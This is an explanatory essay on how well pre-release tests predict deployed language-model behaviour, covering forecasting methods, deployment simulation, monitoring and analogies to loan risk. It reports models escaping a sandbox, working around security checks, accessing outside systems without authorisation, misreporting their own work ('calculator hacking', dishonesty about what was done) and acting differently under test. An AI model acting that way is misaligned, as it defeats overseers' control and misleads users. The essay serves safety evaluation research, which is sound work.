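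The new model often kept trying when it was blocked. In one case, OpenAI staff gave it a public benchmark that involves training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The benchmark's instructions asked entrants to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed those instructions instead, and spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to prevent such outside contact. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method and used it. In another case, a security check blocked the model, and its recorded reasoning showed that it deliberately worked around the check.

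Short tests can miss such behaviour even if they measure it accurately. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of taking a serious unauthorised action in each hour of work. A test of one-hour tasks will show this about once in 1,000 runs, but the chance of it happening in a 48-hour task is 4.7%. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so the hourly risk may also rise as the work goes on. In that case, results from short tasks are a poor guide to long ones, just as default rates in a loan's first year are a poor guide to later defaults.

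Length also matters because actions that each look acceptable can together lead to something the user would never have approved. OpenAI's new monitor therefore reviews the whole session and can pause it until the user has looked at it. The company also trained the model to retain instructions for longer and built new evaluations from the earlier failures. It then restored limited access for staff. OpenAI doesn't say how long the failures took to come to light, but they were found before any public release, among a restricted group of employees whose sessions it was monitoring.

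OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on a machine, but it timed out. If OpenAI rated the command low partly because it timed out, the rating reflects the outcome more than the danger. OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access, which is encouraging but a short record. The replays also covered only kinds of failure that the company already knew about.

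AI agents also accessed outside organisations' systems without permission several times during 2026. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that many of the known cases involved internal OpenAI models never meant for release. After one of these incidents, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and that the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

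The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got a less reassuring result from its own simulations. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated attacks that nobody had authorised. Both results can be right, since the tests put the models in different situations. But a developer that looked only at the test built from its own incident would have concluded that the problem was solved. The number of cases also matters, since by the rule of three even 100 cases without a failure would leave an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate.

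### GPT-6.1 Astra, which failed its tests

Tests before release have also stopped a model from launching. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. But Mint reports that it was better at finishing difficult tasks without help and less inclined to give up, so a company that measured only how many tasks a model completed would have preferred it. Jain described a trade-off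 between keeping a model within its limits and having it persist when a task becomes hard.

OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, but by September 2026 it was testing for the kinds of faults Jain described. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, avoids deceiving users and behaves well in realistic work settings. OpenAI had also introduced an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as people intend and could block even internal use.

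Earlier that summer, test results had slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that internal evaluations could not rule out "critical" hacking ability. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. The concern was what the model could do if it misbehaved or someone misused it. OpenAI released it in September with stronger protections.

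OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody will find out how it would have behaved with the public. It might have caused serious trouble, or its faults might have been rare enough to be only a nuisance. A bank likewise can't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans. If the alarm was false, the delay seems to have been modest. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. That was seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

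### Why the published cases give no failure rate

Companies publish accounts like those above when something has gone wrong, so updates that pass their tests and then behave well go unreported. Companies also rarely announce that they have stopped a faulty version before release. Mint calls the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra rare, but it may only be rare for companies to disclose such decisions.

Suppose a company prepares 100 updates and publishes a report on every faulty one that reaches users. Two very different histories would lead to the same two reports:

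| | Faulty updates | Stopped by tests | Released and reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests catch 90% of faulty updates | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Tests catch none | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The published reports describe two failures of testing and no successes. They can show that a certain kind of fault can pass a certain kind of test, but not how often this happens or whether it is becoming more common.

OpenAI supplied part of the missing information for GPT-4o when it said it had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If that number includes the update it withdrew, the failure rate was one in five, but with so few updates the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%. OpenAI also gave the number only because one update had failed. A company whose updates had all gone well would have had no reason to publish a count, so counts published this way tend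 to make failures look too common.

Other gaps make failures look rarer than they are. Users could notice most of the faults described here, such as flattery or Thai characters in an English answer. A model that wrote slightly less secure code might cause no complaints for years, and its release would count as a success. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Sheahan (2026) accepts that some failures will appear only under the full range of real use, and describes using AI models to find them from users' responses. This method should reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but only if users react to them.

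The published cases may also leave out models that behave differently when they are being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. None of the companies blamed this for the faults described above, but a model that behaved badly only when it was unlikely to be caught would be among the least likely to appear in a company's account of its faults.

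Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of their mistakes, and a developer that published nothing would have a cleaner public record even if it had as many faults or more.

To estimate a failure rate, researchers would need to list every release in some period, including those the company stopped, and follow each one for the same length of time using the same definition of failure. Asquith and colleagues did much the same for junk bonds. No such list of model releases is public. However, before releasing a model, developers can try to forecast how often it will misbehave, then compare the forecast with what happens.

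## Estimating a deployed model's behaviour from its tests

If a developer runs 10,000 tests on a language model without a failure, the rule of three shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.03%. At 100 million requests a day, that bound allows up to 30,000 failures daily, even if the tests perfectly resemble real use. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need about 300 million tests without a failure.

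Developers can learn more from their tests by measuring how close the model came to failing each one, and by choosing tests that resemble what people actually ask.

### Forecasting rare failures

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt may get a harmless answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) got more information out of each test by measuring the prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. One way to estimate it is to ask the same question many times. If the behaviour is a particular sentence, researchers can instead calculate its probability directly from the model, even if the model would write it only once in a billion answers.

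Much of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that these often follow a regular pattern. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and assume that the score exceeded by only one prompt in n rises in a straight line with the logarithm of n:

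Q(n) = c + d × log n

They fit c and d to the ten highest scores in the test set, then extend the line to the number of requests expected in use.

Suppose that in a set of 1,000 test prompts, one in 100 has at least a 1 in 10⁸ chance of causing a failure, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4. On a straight line, it halves again with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts:

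| One prompt in | Has at least this chance of causing a failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 32% | Forecast |

If the model answers each of the 1,000 test prompts once, the chance of seeing a failure is about 0.01%. Adding up the probabilities along the line gives about six failures per million requests. The rule of three, which uses only the fact that none of the 1,000 tests failed, gives an upper limit of 3,000 per million.

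To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write up to 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, which is the more dangerous error. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores was too low in 72% of cases.

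A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast anywhere from 0.1% to 10% would count as a success if the riskiest prompt really works 1% of the time. The forecasts were closer in a test of 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities. The researchers forecast the highest chance that the model would choose an answer such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, and their average error was 5 percentage points. However, the questions were multiple choice, and a model's answers may differ from what it does when it is free to act.

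Jones and colleagues made forecasts across at most about a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. Going from 10,000 tests to a single day of 100 million requests is a ten-thousandfold increase. They expect the trend to continue that far, but checking this would have required millions or billions of prompts.

They also assumed that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same distribution, and didn't study what happens when the distributions differ. The assumption is especially doubtful for deliberate misuse, because attackers can change their prompts in response to the model. Releasing the model then changes the behaviour the developer is trying to predict, as in the Lucas critique.

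### Training a model to fail predictably

The line can be badly wrong if people use a rare, riskier kind of prompt that was missing from the tests. A better forecasting method won't help if a model's scores on common prompts are a poor guide to its scores on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, therefore tried changing the model instead of the method.

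Researchers gave a small language model a secret password and told it never to reveal it. Each prompt tried to get the password, and its risk was the probability that the model's next word would be the password. During training, the researchers repeatedly split the prompts into a small set, representing the tests, and a large set, representing real use. They used the small set to forecast the highest risks in the large set, then adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error.

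A model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. In an early version of the experiment, training made the forecast more accurate but raised the riskiest new prompt's chance of success from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum prevented this by using a prompt's score to adjust the model only when the adjustment would lower that score.

They then tested a distribution shift. The small set contained only the mildest type of prompt, and the large set contained only four other types. Before training, the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases (seven passwords in each of ten runs). The researchers measured errors in powers of ten and squared them, so a forecast that was wrong by a factor of 100 had a squared error of 4. The average squared errors were:

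| Model and prompts | Average squared error | Equivalent to being wrong by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, same mix in both sets | 3.08 | 60 |
| Untrained, different types | 13.83 | 5,000 |
| Untrained, different types, forecast corrected afterwards | 1.18 | 12 |
| Trained, different types | 0.46 | 5 |

In the third row, the researchers left the model unchanged and corrected the forecasts using the errors they had found with other passwords. This removed most of the error. Training did better, and also cut the riskiest prompt's chance of success by about 21 orders of magnitude. When a leak is that unlikely, it hardly matters whether the forecast is wrong by a factor of five or twelve, so the lower risk may be the more useful result. Ordinary safety training can lower risk too. In a second version of the shift experiment, with stricter instructions to protect the password, it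 gave an error of 1.16, compared with 0.84 for the new method.

The model was very small by current standards, with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). More importantly, the researchers anticipated the shift and trained the model on samples of the harder prompts. They state that the experiment doesn't test an unforeseen change. A lender could do the equivalent only if it already had data on how similar loans performed when house prices fell.

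The forecasts were also unreliable for prompts from real people. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For each of the eleven untrained models they tested, which had up to 32 billion parameters, forecasts from 44 prompts were typically too low for at least some numbers of later prompts. At the number of later prompts where each model's forecasts were worst, the typical shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to 246, with no clear relation to the model's size.

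The first attempts to train models on these prompts show the risk of relying on one measure. The forecast improved in all 12 runs, but the trained models that the researchers tried out gave no usable answer to any of 16 ordinary prompts, and most of their replies consisted of asterisks. The safeguard meant to preserve normal behaviour compared the models at the wrong point in their output. With gentler training and a corrected safeguard, the squared error fell by a factor of 3.2, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

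### The gap between tests and use

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the fact that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. They write that test scores often seem to overstate how useful a model is, because tests leave out much of the complexity of real work, such as unfamiliar software and unusual problems. Developers also have trouble tracking all the products that other companies build on their models, so they can't test each use in advance. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

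Records from actual use can also be a poor guide to a system's behaviour, because companies often collect them for other purposes. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that records kept to satisfy a regulator or to monitor a system can't by themselves show which system is safer. Their main example is driverless cars in California, where companies testing them had to report disengagements, the occasions when automated driving ended and a person took over. But each company chose its own roads and vehicles, and the reports left out tests on private roads, in other states and in simulation. A company could have few disengagements because its cars drove well or because it tested them on easy roads.

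Federal crash reports have different problems. Several reports can describe the same crash, some companies have better access to information about their crashes than others, and the reports don't include the number of miles driven.

The same problem can arise with language models. Suppose one model receives 500 complaints a month from a billion requests, and another receives 100 from 50 million. The first has 0.5 complaints per million requests and the second has 2. Even these rates are comparable only if people ask the two models for similar things and are equally likely to complain.

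Lin and colleagues propose that, before making a comparison, evaluators state which ability they mean to measure, which events count, how many opportunities there were for those events, what the conditions were, and what they are comparing against. They argue for this method but didn't test whether it leads to better decisions. They accept that the company running a system usually has both the best data on it and an interest in the result. They would rather have the company publish its definitions and let others repeat the analysis than exclude its evidence.

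### Tests on recent real requests

OpenAI has tried to narrow the gap by testing new models on past users' conversations with older ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information and everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The researchers used the share of bad replies as their forecast of the rate after release. Once the model was released, they ran the same check on real conversations with it to compare the two rates.

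The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They made the predictions for earlier models in hindsight.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction 84% of the time. In cases where the method could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, it was right 92% of the time and the usual tests were right 54% of the time.

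A much simpler forecast was harder to beat. Williams and colleagues compared their GPT-5.4 predictions with the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model:

| Actual change in the rate | Kinds of misbehaviour | Simulation closer than assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.5 times | 9 | 3 |
| At least 1.5 times | 11 | 8 |

Across all 20 kinds, the researchers found no evidence that the simulation was more accurate on average than the old rate. The old rate is a backward-looking measure, and it did well because many rates barely changed. The simulation was more useful for the rates that changed more, but a developer doesn't know in advance which those will be.

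The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. This should have reproduced its actual rates, but several kinds of misbehaviour occurred at different rates because the simulation's software and tools differed from those in ChatGPT. If the simulation had matched ChatGPT perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what people asked therefore caused less error than flaws in the simulation, which OpenAI can probably fix.

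That is encouraging evidence about distribution shift, but the shift was small because people were moving from one chat model to a similar one a few months newer. Williams and colleagues also tested a larger shift by replacing recent conversations with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. When used to predict which of two models would misbehave less, the old conversations still gave the right answer about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This result matters to outsiders, who can't see OpenAI's private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, write that governments and independent researchers also need ways to evaluate models under realistic conditions.

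Even a good forecast may not stay accurate for long. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next. OpenAI adjusted its instructions to the models during those weeks, so changes in what people asked may explain only part of the variation. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations available.

The method finds problems before the new model is released if they are common enough and past conversations include the kind that causes them. An automated search of the simulated replies would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model that did it. But the researchers ran that search after the release, and the behaviour was fairly common. OpenAI says it can't expect to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, a failure at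 that rate would still happen 500 times a day. Past conversations also can't include uses that only the new model makes possible.

Agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) are harder to simulate. Letting an unreleased model repeat an employee's task on live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to predict. In tests with coding agents, Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to imitate the tools' responses. At first, a third model correctly distinguished the real session from the imitation about 88% of the time. When the second model had the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past responses and read-only access to some services, the third model did so only about half the time, no better than guessing.

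Extreme-value forecasts could extend this method to rarer failures. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past use so that the forecast starts from a realistic mix. Williams and colleagues propose oversampling risky conversations and correcting the estimated rate afterwards. Neither approach would reveal a failure that occurs only in a new kind of use.

### Monitoring after release

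Monitoring covers new uses, because it looks at what people are doing with the model now, but it finds faults only after they occur. Sheahan had AI models look through past conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse, then judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's guidelines for its models in conversations with these signs as in others. In one case, a user asked for code to delete certain data from a spreadsheet, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the code and complained that all the data had gone.

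How long a developer takes to find a fault depends on how common the fault is and how many requests the developer checks. Suppose a model handles 100 million requests a day and a fault affects one in a million, so it occurs 100 times a day. If the developer checks one request in 1,000 and recognises the fault half the time, it will take 20 days on average to find a case. By then the fault will have occurred about 2,000 times. Checking every request would reduce the wait to about half an hour but require 1,000 times as many checks.

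Some harms appear too late for any of these checks to catch. If a model gives bad advice about a pension, the user may leave the conversation satisfied and discover the loss decades later. Until then, the developer is in the same position as a bank waiting to see whether a borrower defaults.

Jones and colleagues suggest getting an earlier warning by calculating elicitation probabilities for the prompts people are sending. If the highest probabilities are rising, the developer may be able to act before the model produces its first harmful answer. This would also make the forecast less dependent on old prompts, though the developer would still need to know which harmful answer to look for.

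### How testing a model differs from assessing loans

A developer can rerun its tests and construct the conditions it wants to study. A lender sees each past loan's outcome only once, under the house prices and interest rates of the time, and has to estimate from other loans what would have happened under different conditions. In the formula for the future loss rate, a developer can measure r, the response to given conditions, while a lender often has to infer it.

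Suppose a developer worries that a model gives worse advice to angry users. It can write the same questions in a calm and an angry tone, and may find within a day that the model fails on 0.1% of the calm versions and 2% of the angry ones. If 5% of users are angry, the overall failure rate will be about 0.2%. If 20% are, it will be about 0.5%. The developer can't learn from these tests what share of users will be angry, just as an investor in 2005 couldn't learn from loan files how likely house prices were to fall. The developer also has to think of testing angry users and imitate them realistically.

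A lender does have the advantage that its borrowers differ. When house prices fell, many households with savings or secure jobs kept paying. Identical copies of a model give answers that vary somewhat by chance, but if one copy handles a certain kind of request badly, they all do. Bengio and colleagues warn that a few models now support products in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so one fault can appear in all of those products at once. Models from different developers also seem to process information in similar ways, so they may share weaknesses. Using two of them may therefore add less protection than expected, as with two versions of a program.

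Because all copies of a model are identical, testing one copy tests them all, and a developer that finds a fault can often correct it everywhere. A lender, by contrast, can't go back and check the incomes of people it has already lent to. But corrections can disrupt businesses that have built products on the model, and a developer that has published a model's parameters can't recall the copies that other people have downloaded.
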